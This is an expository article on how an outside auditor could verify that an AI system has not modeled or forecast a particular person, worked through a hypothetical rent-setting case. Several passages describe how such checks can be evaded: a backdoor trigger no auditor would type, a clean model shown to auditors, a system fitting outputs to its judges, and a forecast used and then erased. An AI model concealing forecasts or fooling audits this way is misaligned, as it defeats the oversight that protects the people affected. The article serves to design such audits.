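# Verifying that an AI system has not modeled or forecast particular people

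## What is to be verified, and why anyone would ask

Some AI systems can predict what a particular person will do. A developer may promise that its system makes no such predictions about certain people, or that it makes them but doesn't use them. Verification means checking that promise from outside, with evidence that someone who distrusts the developer could accept. A promise from the system itself adds little, because its denial that it has a model of someone is an output that also needs checking.

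In a hypothetical case, Ana's landlord uses a powerful AI system to write lease-renewal offers. Ana wants to know whether the system predicts how large a rent increase she would accept before moving out. The company that built the system replies that it holds no forecast of her choices, and a tenants' association hires an outside auditor to check this claim.

The auditor's first trouble is that the company's reply could mean any of four things:

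1. The system stores no model of Ana.
2. The system has formed no forecast of what Ana will do.
3. The system has used no forecast of Ana, in the rent offer or anywhere else.
4. The system has no ability to form a forecast of Ana.

Storing a model of a person, forming a forecast about her and using a forecast can each happen without the others. Suppose the system's training data contained nothing about Ana, but the landlord pastes in five years of her letters and asks what rent increase she would accept. The system answers six percent. It stored no model of her, but it formed a forecast from the letters and general knowledge. Or suppose the training data included a newspaper story about Ana's fight to stay in her building after a flood, and nobody has ever asked the system about her. Then it may store a model of Ana without having formed any forecast. The system can also form a forecast that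 goes unused, if the landlord raises every tenant's rent by a flat four percent. And it can use a forecast it never formed, if a tenant-scoring firm sells the landlord a prediction and the system reads it in.

Inability is nearly the strongest of the four claims about the present, but it does not cover the past. If the company removes the system's ability to forecast in June, it can still use a forecast saved in a spreadsheet in March to set the rent in September. A system may also store a good deal about Ana and still be unable to forecast her, because what it stores predicts her no better than a stranger's guess would.

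### Better than a guess about people like her

A *person-specific forecast* is a prediction about an identifiable individual that is more accurate than one made from the groups the person belongs to. The *group baseline* is the accuracy reachable from general facts such as age, sex or occupation, without knowing who the person is. If most nurses in their forties who rent in Ana's city accept a five percent rent increase, a system that predicts the same for Ana has not made a person-specific forecast, even if it turns out to be right.

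How far the two differ is an empirical question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 American adults and interviewed each for about two hours. They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version, to answer further questions as each participant would. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American opinion survey, always picking the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. The model was right 60.4 percent of the time when given demographic facts, and 72.8 percent when given both the interview and the survey. The participants themselves, answering again two weeks later, matched their earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The personal material therefore added about 12 points to the model's accuracy, out of the 19 that would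 have made it as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers. In economic games for real money, the personal material did not improve the forecasts. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interview and survey. Ana's decision about her rent is also about money, so it may not be as predictable as a survey answer.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "digital twins" with the real people on 164 new outcomes. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between twin and human as a fraction of the scale's range, so answering 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 using demographics alone, a difference well within chance, and 0.629 for random answers. The full twins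 did better than the demographic ones on another measure, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers across people, scoring 0.197 against 0.145. The auditor therefore has to choose the measure before testing, because the same twin can look like a person-specific forecast on one measure and a group baseline on the other.

### Where a forecast could be, and what the auditor may see

Most current systems are built around a neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one input, and they are lost afterwards unless somebody records them. The *training data* are the text and other material used to set the weights. *Tools* are outside programs the system can call, such as a web search or the landlord's tenant database. The newspaper story about Ana could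 have left a trace in the weights, a forecast of her might exist for a second in the activations, and the system may be able to retrieve her letters with one database query.

How many of these places the auditor can inspect depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor only choose inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further to see what that reveals. There are many intermediate levels, including one where the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. Outside-the-box access covers records, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and the developer's own test results.

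White-box access is less complete than its name suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it typically excludes the training data, so an auditor with every weight might still not know whether the model was trained on the newspaper story. The same paper defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it at least yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

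The auditor could go further and control the hardware, which would let them check what program the machines actually ran. Whether that is worth demanding depends on how honest the developer is. An honest developer may still be mistaken, for example because nobody at the company knew that the newspaper's archive was in the training data or that a contractor had connected the tenant database. A deceptive developer may give the auditor a clean model and run another one for the landlord, or train the system to give no information when Ana's name comes up.

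*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) builds its scheme of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around this difference between error and fraud. The paper is about developers' claims of safety and security, but the scheme can be applied fairly easily to Ana's case.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months of queries to several model versions, and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
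| AAL-2 | Months of partial internal access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

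The two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only the upper two offer much assurance against a company that sets out to deceive. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. They put the cost of the lowest level at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and of the upper two at several million dollars a year. A tenants' association will not spend that much on one tenant, so in practice an audit would have to cover a promise made to many people.

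### Reasons to ask

Privacy is the most obvious reason to ask. A good forecast reveals the rent at which Ana would leave, even though she never told her landlord. It may do so even after she has used a legal right to have her data erased. There is a market for such forecasts. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a startup that simulates human decisions, recently raised $100 million.

A second reason is the risk of manipulation. A system that can predict how Ana responds to different wordings of an offer needs little more to choose the wording that works on her. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the dangers of building AI systems that model people, makes this point about models of humans in general. It also argues that if a system models the people who judge its outputs, an output that looks good is weaker evidence that it is good, because the system may have fitted it to the judges.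 This should concern the auditor who checks on Ana, since the system might forecast the auditor too.

Self-determination is harder to pin down. Ana may feel that if her choice is already written down somewhere it is no longer quite hers, even if nobody reads it. Philosophers have long argued over a religious version of this worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), revised in February 2026, sets out in ten steps. Put in terms of Ana, and shortened:

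1. Yesterday an infallible being believed that Ana will sign the lease tomorrow.
2. Nobody can now do anything about the past, and so nobody can do anything about that belief.
3. Necessarily, if the being believed that she will sign, she will sign.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other either.
5. So Ana cannot do otherwise than sign. If a free act requires the ability to do otherwise, she does not sign freely.

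This argument depends on the foreknowledge being infallible. Ordinary foreknowledge, a well-founded belief that comes true, threatens nobody's freedom, because events could have proved it wrong. The same is true of forecasts from a system that is right 73 percent of the time, or even 99 percent. Anyone who applies the argument to an AI forecast has to say what takes the place of infallibility.

One old reply holds that God is outside time, so there was no belief *yesterday*. Peter van Inwagen's *What does an omniscient being know about the future?* (2008) counters with a "freedom-denying prophetic object". Even a timeless God could create a stone slab announcing that van Inwagen will answer his phone on a certain morning in 2034, and that slab would exist in time. Nathan Huffine takes up the example in *Limits on god, freedom for humans* (2025). In his story, as CU Boulder's *Scholar considers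 limits on God and freedom for humans* retells it, a woman named Ellie skips work for the beach, where a bottle washes up with a message from 102 BC predicting that she would. Had she gone to work, the message would have been false and God mistaken, which is absurd. The bottle existed throughout her life, so at no point could she have done otherwise.

Huffine argues that the possibility of such a prophecy threatens freedom, even if no one ever writes one. He therefore defends *limited foreknowledge*, the view that God knows only what God can know without endangering human freedom. He accepts the awkward consequence that Jesus's prophecies could have turned out wrong, and he aims only to neutralize the objections of two recent critics, Todd and Arbour. If something like this held for AI systems, Ana would have to care about the system's ability to forecast her, and the company's promise never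 to use that ability would not reassure her as long as the company had it.

Compatibilists in this debate think that foreknowledge takes no freedom away. In *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will*, Balaguer and Chan (2025) start from eternalism, the view that past, present and future things all exist. On that view, Ana's signature already exists at a later time, and an omniscient being would know of it. But its existence implies nothing about what causes it. A decision made in 1939 is settled by now, and nobody infers from this that it was unfree. The same should hold for a decision in 2028. Balaguer and Chan concede that foreknowledge excludes one kind of freedom, which requires that no earlier state of the world, together with the laws of nature, entail the decision, but they think nobody should care about that kind.

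Another compatibilist argument goes back to Augustine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, removing God's foreknowledge would change nothing about what happened or why. An audit can apply the same test to a forecast of Ana. An unused forecast passes, but one that sets her rent offer fails, because without it her options would be different. So a compatibilist can be untroubled by a forecast nobody uses and still object to one that somebody does.

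### A system that may not model minds

Some AI safety researchers have considered making an AI that really is unable to model anyone in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks on request (a "genie") and that its designers have kept from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such a system might understand materials and machines extremely well but people hardly at all, and so have difficulty manipulating its programmers.

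Arbital acknowledges that the designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a person, including attempts to model anything that people partly affect. That last requirement is very hard to meet because it covers so much. Next year's vacancy rate in Ana's building, for example, depends on Ana, so forecasting it partly means forecasting her. *Thoughts on Human Models* finds the same problem in tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people. A transit system is for riders, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it.

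Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI models it. Arbital grants that this might solve much of the problem if the AI never gets around the list of approved subjects, but also considers an AI that opens a new human-modeling domain every second, which would require 86,400 approvals a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy 900 people working eight-hour shifts. A commenter on the page doubts the whole idea, arguing that hardly anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness, and that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it. Ana's request is narrower than a ban on modeling minds, but her auditor would still need someone to recognize when a computation is about her.

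### Refuting is easier than confirming

Suppose the auditor disconnects the system's tools, gives it only Ana's name and city, and asks 20 yes-or-no questions about choices she is going to make. The system gets all 20 right, while the group baseline is right 60 percent of the time on such questions. If the questions are independent, someone guessing at the baseline rate would get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6 to the 20th power). The company can no longer say that the system is unable to forecast Ana, or that it stores nothing about her, since the facts about her could only have come from the weights. One accurate forecast can therefore refute a claim of absence, but it must be too detailed for the group baseline to explain, so a single right answer to a yes-or-no question is not enough.

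Even so, the 20 answers do not rule out two of the company's possible meanings. They do not show that the system had made a forecast of Ana before the auditor asked for one, which would take a log or some other trace. They also do not show that a forecast affected her rent. The auditor would need evidence that the offer would have been different without it.

Suppose instead that the auditor tries 3,000 prompts and gets nothing better than the baseline. Even if those prompts were a random sample of everything anyone might type, the auditor could say only with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one prompt in a thousand brings out a forecast of Ana. If one in ten thousand does, 3,000 attempts will miss it about three times in four. The sample is also not random. Casper and colleagues observe that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators rely on their own judgment of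 which ones are relevant. They also observe that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A company with something to hide would choose a trigger that no auditor is likely to type. More failures would lower the estimate for the kinds of prompts the auditor thought to try, but even three million would not prove that the forecast is absent.

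## Theory: why a capable system can forecast people without storing forecasts

No number of failed prompts can prove that a forecast of Ana is absent, so it would help to know from theory which systems must be able to predict their surroundings. The slogan of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a fixed rule, which may be to do the same thing whatever happens. By that standard, a landlord who raises every rent by four percent would count as a model of Ana, regardless of what she does.

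Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about *agents*, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines each action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. They define a *world model* as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to turn one situation into another. If an agent is good enough at enough different goals, its policy alone determines such a model, and anyone who can query the agent freely can work out the model.

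The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many situations, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any situation to any other, it has at least two actions to choose from, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent does not randomize. Its goals can string together up to n steps ("get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher") or offer a choice between several such strings. The number n is the *depth* of the goal.
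- On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

Let p be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and p̂ the estimate recovered from the policy. Then, for any n above 1,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the goals get longer and as the agent fails less, so longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs goals about ten times as long as a perfect agent's to give the same error bound.

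### Reading Ana's acceptance rate from a series of bets

Suppose the landlord's system is an agent of this kind, and the auditor wants to know how often it expects Ana to accept a six percent increase. The auditor gives it a goal that it can reach by winning either of two bets. Both require it to make Ana the same offer 100 times. One bet wins if she accepts at most k of the offers, the other if she accepts more than k. The system picks a bet with its opening move, for which any two actions will do, such as sending a white envelope or a blue one. The procedure then runs as follows:

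1. The auditor sets k to 0 and gives the system the goal.
2. The auditor notes which bet the opening move selects and stops there. Nobody has to make Ana any offers.
3. The auditor raises k by one and asks again, until the system switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
4. The auditor takes the k at which it switched, subtracts one half and divides by 100.

If Ana's true acceptance rate is 0.7, the bet on more than 69 acceptances wins about 55 percent of the time. When the threshold rises to 70, the bet on at most 70 wins about 54 percent of the time. A system that always picks the better bet therefore switches at 70, and the auditor estimates her rate as 69.5 out of 100, or about 0.7. The auditor needs only seven questions to find the switch if each one halves the remaining range.

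A system with a failure rate of 20 percent can choose the worse bet when the two are close and still stay within that rate, but it could switch only at 69, 70 or 71. The general formula gives a looser bound because it has to cover every case. With one hundred offers, the goal has a depth of 201 (the opening move, plus an offer and a reply each time), and the formula allows an error of about five points.

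The real Ana fits this procedure badly. She gets one renewal offer a year, and she would lose patience long before the hundredth, so her acceptance rate would not stay constant. There would also be no way to check that the system is good at winning such bets. Richens and colleagues partly address this second problem. If the agent merely acts consistently with its own model, even a wrong one, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. A switch near 70 then shows which rate the system acts on, but not whether that rate is accurate.

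The rate may also just be the group baseline. The auditor could check this by asking the same questions about an unnamed nurse of Ana's age in the same city. A clearly different switching point would suggest that the system uses something about Ana herself.

Two later papers make the bets more practical. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For Ana, the auditor could ask the system to bet on either three acceptances in a row or a single refusal. At a rate of 0.7, three acceptances have a probability of 0.34 and one refusal has a probability of 0.30, so a perfect agent bets on the acceptances. If the auditor changes the three acceptances to four, their probability falls to 0.24, so the agent bets on the refusal. From these two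 choices, the auditor can infer that the rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a method that needs no repetition. The agent chooses between a bet on one event, such as Ana signing this September, and a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the bet on Ana to a lottery with a 65 percent chance of winning but not to one with a 75 percent chance, it is acting on a probability between the two. Nayebi proved that a plain choice between betting that she will sign and betting that she won't reveals only whether the probability is above or below one half, even if the agent plays perfectly, so the lottery is essential. With ten lotteries and no mistakes by the agent, the estimate's typical error is at most 0.05, but even a one percent average shortfall on the bets raises that limit to 0.15.

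Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in an artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure still worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the assumption of a bounded failure rate. Because the agents had an explicit model built in, the experiment tests how well the procedure extracts a model, not whether agents without one must learn it.

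### Agents that randomize or see only part of the world

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and no landlord's system sees everything that matters about a tenant. Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomizes, the auditor looks for the point where the more probable opening move changes. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that picks every bet by tossing a coin wins at least half as often as the best agent and reveals nothing. For n offers, so again a depth of 2n + 1, the bound becomes

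|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With 100 offers, a rate of 0.7 and a failure rate of 20 percent, this allows an error of about eight percentage points, compared with five under the original theorem. A system that randomizes can therefore have a somewhat less accurate model, but it still needs one.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the situation, which is surprising because the agent might be unable to tell any two situations apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to what really happens, so the agent has to know the odds to choose the right bet, even if it never finds out whether it won. The proof also assumes the agent can take as long as it likes and move at random between attempts, so the result might not hold if delay were penalized.

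The result can also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Suppose the landlord's system sees only payments, and the landlord judges it by payments. It then has to predict whether rent will arrive for apartment 12, but not whether Ana pays it herself or has moved out and left a subtenant, because that makes no difference to its success.

With a real system, the auditor would also see only one choice at a time and have to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such questions, lists the effect of this sampling as an open problem for a closely related theorem about causal models. It also lists the question of whose concepts a recovered model uses. In the bets about Ana, the auditor decides what counts as an acceptance, but a system might divide up her behavior in a way that no auditor would think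 to ask about.

### Which systems need a model of Ana

The theorem concerns only what the agent's goals depend on. Nayebi makes the general point that agents need only the distinctions that their tasks test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for agents that are competent only with certain actions in certain situations. Such an agent must contain a partial model covering those actions, but the proof doesn't require it to model the rest. The paper's example is a robot arm that stacks blocks on a table. If the arm does this reliably, it must in effect contain a model of what happens when it grips a block, but it doesn't need a model of the person who owns the table.

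A rent-setting tool can be narrow in the same way. Suppose it only has to predict how many of 200 leases tenants will renew, and the average tenant renews with a probability of 0.6. The expected number is 120, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about seven through chance alone. If Ana's true probability is 0.9, treating her as an average tenant lowers the expected number by only 0.3, so the tool can be excellent at this task without a model of her.

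A system that looks only one step ahead can also do without stored forecasts. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the result of its next action need not contain any information about the probabilities of the possible results. If the system only has to choose the wording most likely to get Ana to sign today, it needs to rank the wordings, and the ranking is the same whether two wordings succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time or 20 and 10 percent. The system could still manipulate Ana, because a good ranking is enough for that.

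In all these cases, a system could lack a model of Ana without contradicting the theorem, but this does not prove that it lacks one. The company cannot prove that its tool has no model of her by pointing out that the tool is narrow. If the tool is built on a general language model, its narrow purpose is also little evidence of what the underlying model can do.

The theorem applies more strongly to a system that governs or advises Ana. Suppose a housing agency uses one to keep her in stable housing for five years, through rent changes, repairs and disputes, or Ana asks one to plan her next ten years. Success then depends repeatedly on how she responds. If the system does well across many such goals, its policy must encode her response rates to some accuracy. A company that advertises this kind of competence with individual clients can hardly claim that its system cannot forecast them. It can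 still claim that the system did not use a forecast in a particular decision. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

Such a system might get the information it needs very late. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out from experience which of several hidden situations they are in. Suppose Ana sends the same polite note about renewal whether or not she has a job offer in another city. If she has an offer, only a discount will keep her; otherwise the usual increase is better. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent comes close enough to the best result in both cases, its memory must differ between them by the time the note arrives. If both cases call for the same reply, its memory may be the same in both. Memory here means whatever the agent retains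 from its history with her, so letters it read that morning would be enough, and its weights could contain nothing about her.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) suggests comparing results with the controlling system switched on and off. If the results are much simpler to describe with the system on, the system very likely carries information about what it controls. Suppose Ana used to pay her rent at irregular times, but pays on the first of every month after her landlord's system starts sending reminders. The system probably carries information about tenants' behavior, but sending everyone in the building the same reminder might have had the same effect on Ana. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the system has a model of her.

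### Why there may be no separate forecast to find

Even where the theorem guarantees a model, it doesn't show where the model is. An auditor who searched the system for a file on Ana, or a neuron that responds to her name, would probably not find one, because a neural network usually spreads one feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

Three features can share two neurons, for example. The neurons' two values can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with each feature given its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which the network can treat as zero. Errors arise when several features occur together, so the scheme works best when that is rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.,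 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Whatever a large model stores about Ana could share its neurons with facts about thousands of other things, in which case switching off the neurons that respond to her name would damage those facts too.

Networks also learn attributes that nobody trained them to recognize. Song and Shmatikov named this *overlearning* in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020). They trained one network only to classify faces as male or female, yet its internal representations also distinguished people's races and identities. For some tasks, training the network to hide the unwanted attribute did not prevent overlearning. Later work found the same tendency in networks that predict sequences. Li and colleagues (2022) trained one only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then recovered the position of the pieces from its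 activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered the coordinates of cities and the years in which historical figures died from language models trained on ordinary text. A system may therefore have learned to predict tenants even if its developer truthfully reports that it never trained the system to do so.

Finally, one network can make forecasts without having a separate part for them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes choosing an action and predicting its consequences as two queries to the same predictor. The first predicts the next action from the situation so far, and the second predicts what happens next from the situation and the action. A language model learns to do both because its training text describes both actions and their consequences. If the landlord's prompt ends with "Ana read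 the offer of six percent and decided to", the model's next words are a forecast, produced by the same weights it would use to complete a recipe.

The system computes a forecast of this kind, an *assembled forecast*, on demand from general knowledge and whatever facts are at hand. Little of it needs to be about Ana, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60 percent of tenants like her accept a six percent increase, so the odds of acceptance are 1.5 to 1, and that her letters contain three relevant facts. By Bayes' rule, each fact multiplies the odds by its frequency among tenants who accept, divided by its frequency among those who leave.

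| Fact in the letters | Among those who accept | Among those who leave | Odds of acceptance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She once fought to stay in the building | 30% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 (82%) |
| Her child goes to school nearby | 40% | 20% | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| She has asked how much notice she must give | 15% | 30% | 4.5 to 1 (82%) |

The calculation assumes the facts are independent of each other once we know whether a tenant accepts or leaves. If the tenants who fight to stay are mostly the ones with children at the school, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice and the forecast is overconfident. A language model can combine the same information without doing this arithmetic explicitly.

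Every percentage in the table describes tenants in general, and the only facts about Ana are the three in the prompt. The figure of 82 percent did not exist until the landlord pasted in the letters, and it may not exist after the conversation ends. Deleting everything about Ana from the training data would barely change it, because the percentages come from other people. For the same reason, differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's training data can affect the output, would not prevent the forecast. An audit can therefore establish that a system has no stored association with Ana's name and still provide almost no evidence about whether the system can forecast her.

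### Whether an uncomputed forecast counts as a model

Suppose the landlord's system could produce the 82 percent figure in a second, but nobody has asked for it. Does it have a model of Ana?

On one view, a system that can produce a forecast already contains it, just as a road map contains the distance between any two towns on it, even if nobody has measured it. Richens and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that a policy encodes a world model, because a procedure exists that converts one into the other. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) goes further and proves that every good regulator, in the paper's sense, has a model. The proof defines a function that interprets the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

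By this answer, almost anything can contain a model. A table of tenant statistics and Ana's letters together contain the 82 percent figure, since anyone can get it from them by multiplication. To keep the idea useful, the auditor has to ask how much of the forecast came from outside the system. Richens and colleagues raise this concern about probes, since a trained probe may supply part of the model it appears to find. Their own procedure uses only the agent's choices. The auditor's 20 questions addressed the same concern by giving the system only Ana's name and city. If a system also needs her letters, the landlord has supplied the facts about her, and the system contributes only general information about tenants.

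The other answer is no, because a forecast is an event or a written record. Until the system computes one, there is no figure that could leak or affect the rent. A neighbor who could guess what Ana would do, but has never thought about it, has not predicted anything. This fits how people ordinarily talk about predictions, but it leaves the company a loophole. Its system could work out Ana's limit, use it to set her rent, erase the figure and then truthfully report that it holds no forecast of her.

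The better answer depends on what Ana is worried about. If she fears what the landlord might learn next year, the system's ability to forecast her matters even if nobody has used it, because a single question would produce a forecast. If she wants to know why her rent went up last month, an unused ability had no effect on it, and she needs evidence of what the system computed and what the landlord did with the result.

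## Questioning the system from outside

Suppose the company gives the tenants' association only an ordinary account on its system. The auditor can type questions about Ana and use the answers to test which facts the system connects with her name and how well it predicts her choices, though the auditor can't infer either result from the other.

### Facts connected with a name

If the auditor asks what Ana does for a living and the system answers that she is a nurse, it may only have guessed an occupation that is common among women with names like hers. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a test that tries to correct for such guesses. It covers 243 properties of people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions, taken from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. For each property, it supplies sentence templates that the auditor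 fills in with a name and a value, such as "Ana's profession is nurse."

WikiMem does not look at the model's answers. It looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to words. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of a sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a likelier sentence has a lower NLL. The score for a person h and a value v is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

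Here h₀ is a generic subject ("this person") and h′ stands for scrambled versions of the person's name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the sentence is about Ana instead of "this person". The second part subtracts the increase that scrambled names would also produce. Staufer set α, the weight of this correction, to 1.

With invented numbers that cover only the last word of the sentence, a ranking of four occupations might look like this:

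| Occupation | NLL, "this person" | NLL, similar names (average) | NLL, Ana | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Teacher | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Accountant | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Dancer | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 |

"Teacher" is the most likely of these words after Ana's name, but it is likely for everybody. An auditor who only asked the question would probably get this wrong answer and might conclude that the system stores nothing about her. "Nurse" ranks first because its probability rises the most with Ana's name in particular. "Dancer" also becomes much more likely than it is for a generic person, but scrambled versions of the name have nearly the same effect, so the increase comes from the kind of name, not from Ana's specific name.

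With α at 1, the generic person cancels out of the formula. The score for "nurse" is 3.5 − 2.0, the difference between the values for the similar names and for Ana, so the result depends heavily on which similar names the auditor picks. If a scrambled name is still close enough for the model to treat it as Ana's, the correction removes part of the association the auditor is looking for.

In the real test, Staufer ranks each true value against 100 false ones and counts the association as learned if a true value comes first. A second measure, memorization strength, compares the true value's lead over the best false value with the margins typical of the other candidates. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The experiment used only the five most common properties (occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender,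 and citizenship), each in 11 phrasings. On LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the memorization rate was 38.8 percent for the well-known people and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known.

Those figures use a strict count. Staufer describes it in one place as the share of phrasings that put a true value first, and in another as requiring all 11 phrasings to succeed. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for the well-known group rises above 80 percent on every property. Suppose "nurse" comes first for Ana under three of the 11 phrasings. The company passes if all 11 must succeed, but its claim to store nothing about her fails if one success is enough. The share of phrasings is 27 percent, and someone would have to choose a threshold before that could count as a pass or a failure.

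An auditor who wants to refute a claim of absence should use the lenient rule, since a fact that comes out under only three phrasings is still in the system. But testing 11 phrasings also makes a match by chance more likely. If the true value were no more likely to come first than any of the 100 false ones, it would still come first under at least one phrasing in about 10 percent of cases, assuming the phrasings are independent. The auditor can measure the actual rate of false alarms by running the same sentences with invented people, and count only matches in excess of that rate.

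### Ordinary people and lucky guesses

Even the lesser-known people in WikiMem had Wikidata entries, and Ana probably has none. Commercial systems also provide, at most, the probabilities of text they generated, not of a sentence the auditor wrote. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method to both problems. Its tool cuts the last word of a sentence short ("Ana's profession is nu") and asks the system to complete it. The tool repeats this with 20 random two-letter openings and up to five phrasings, which can take 105 requests for one fact. It then checks which complete word appears most often and with what probability.

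*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The confidence scores separated the two groups, but not cleanly for every property. For example, models were highly confident that nonexistent people were ambidextrous or had phone numbers starting with +1.

A group of 303 ordinary EU residents tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on their own names. The model was right at least 60 percent of the time on 11 of the 50 available features, including sex or gender (94.4 percent), sexual orientation (82.9 percent) and eye color (74.3 percent). Its average accuracy across all the features participants selected was 45 percent.

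It is hard to say how much of this is about the individual. Someone who always guessed the most common sexual orientation would probably score about as well as the model. Staufer and Morehouse point out that guessing the most common answer can't explain why the model also did well on rarer traits such as blue eyes. But their method gives the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with random ones, and "bl" is a strong hint. Names also helped the model. It was 50.3 percent accurate for participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background, and 28.4 percent accurate for the others.

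Staufer and colleagues conclude that outputs alone cannot distinguish a memorized record from an inference, a combination of indirect clues or a guess from base rates. The exception is a detail with too many possible values to guess. A random guess at a full date of birth is right less than once in 35,000 tries, so a model that gives the correct date almost certainly got it from its data. For Ana, the auditor should ask about her date of birth or the street named in the newspaper story about the flood, not her eye color.

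Many people share a name, so a system that gives the wrong Ana's occupation may still hold facts about the right one. Adding "the nurse who fought her eviction" to the question identifies her, but it also gives the system clues from which it can guess. The added detail can also make stored facts harder to find. When Staufer added true facts about a person to the test sentences, the memorization rate fell on every model. A system may also identify Ana without her name, from her writing style or circumstances, which is how people link anonymous accounts to their owners.

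### How well models predict particular people

A system that only associates Ana's name with the word "nurse" can predict what she will do no better than the group baseline for nurses. To find out whether it can forecast Ana herself, the auditor has to test its forecasts. The largest such tests so far are the studies of digital twins. Their researchers put each person's data into the prompt, so the results apply to forecasts assembled from that data and are not evidence of what a model stores under a person's name.

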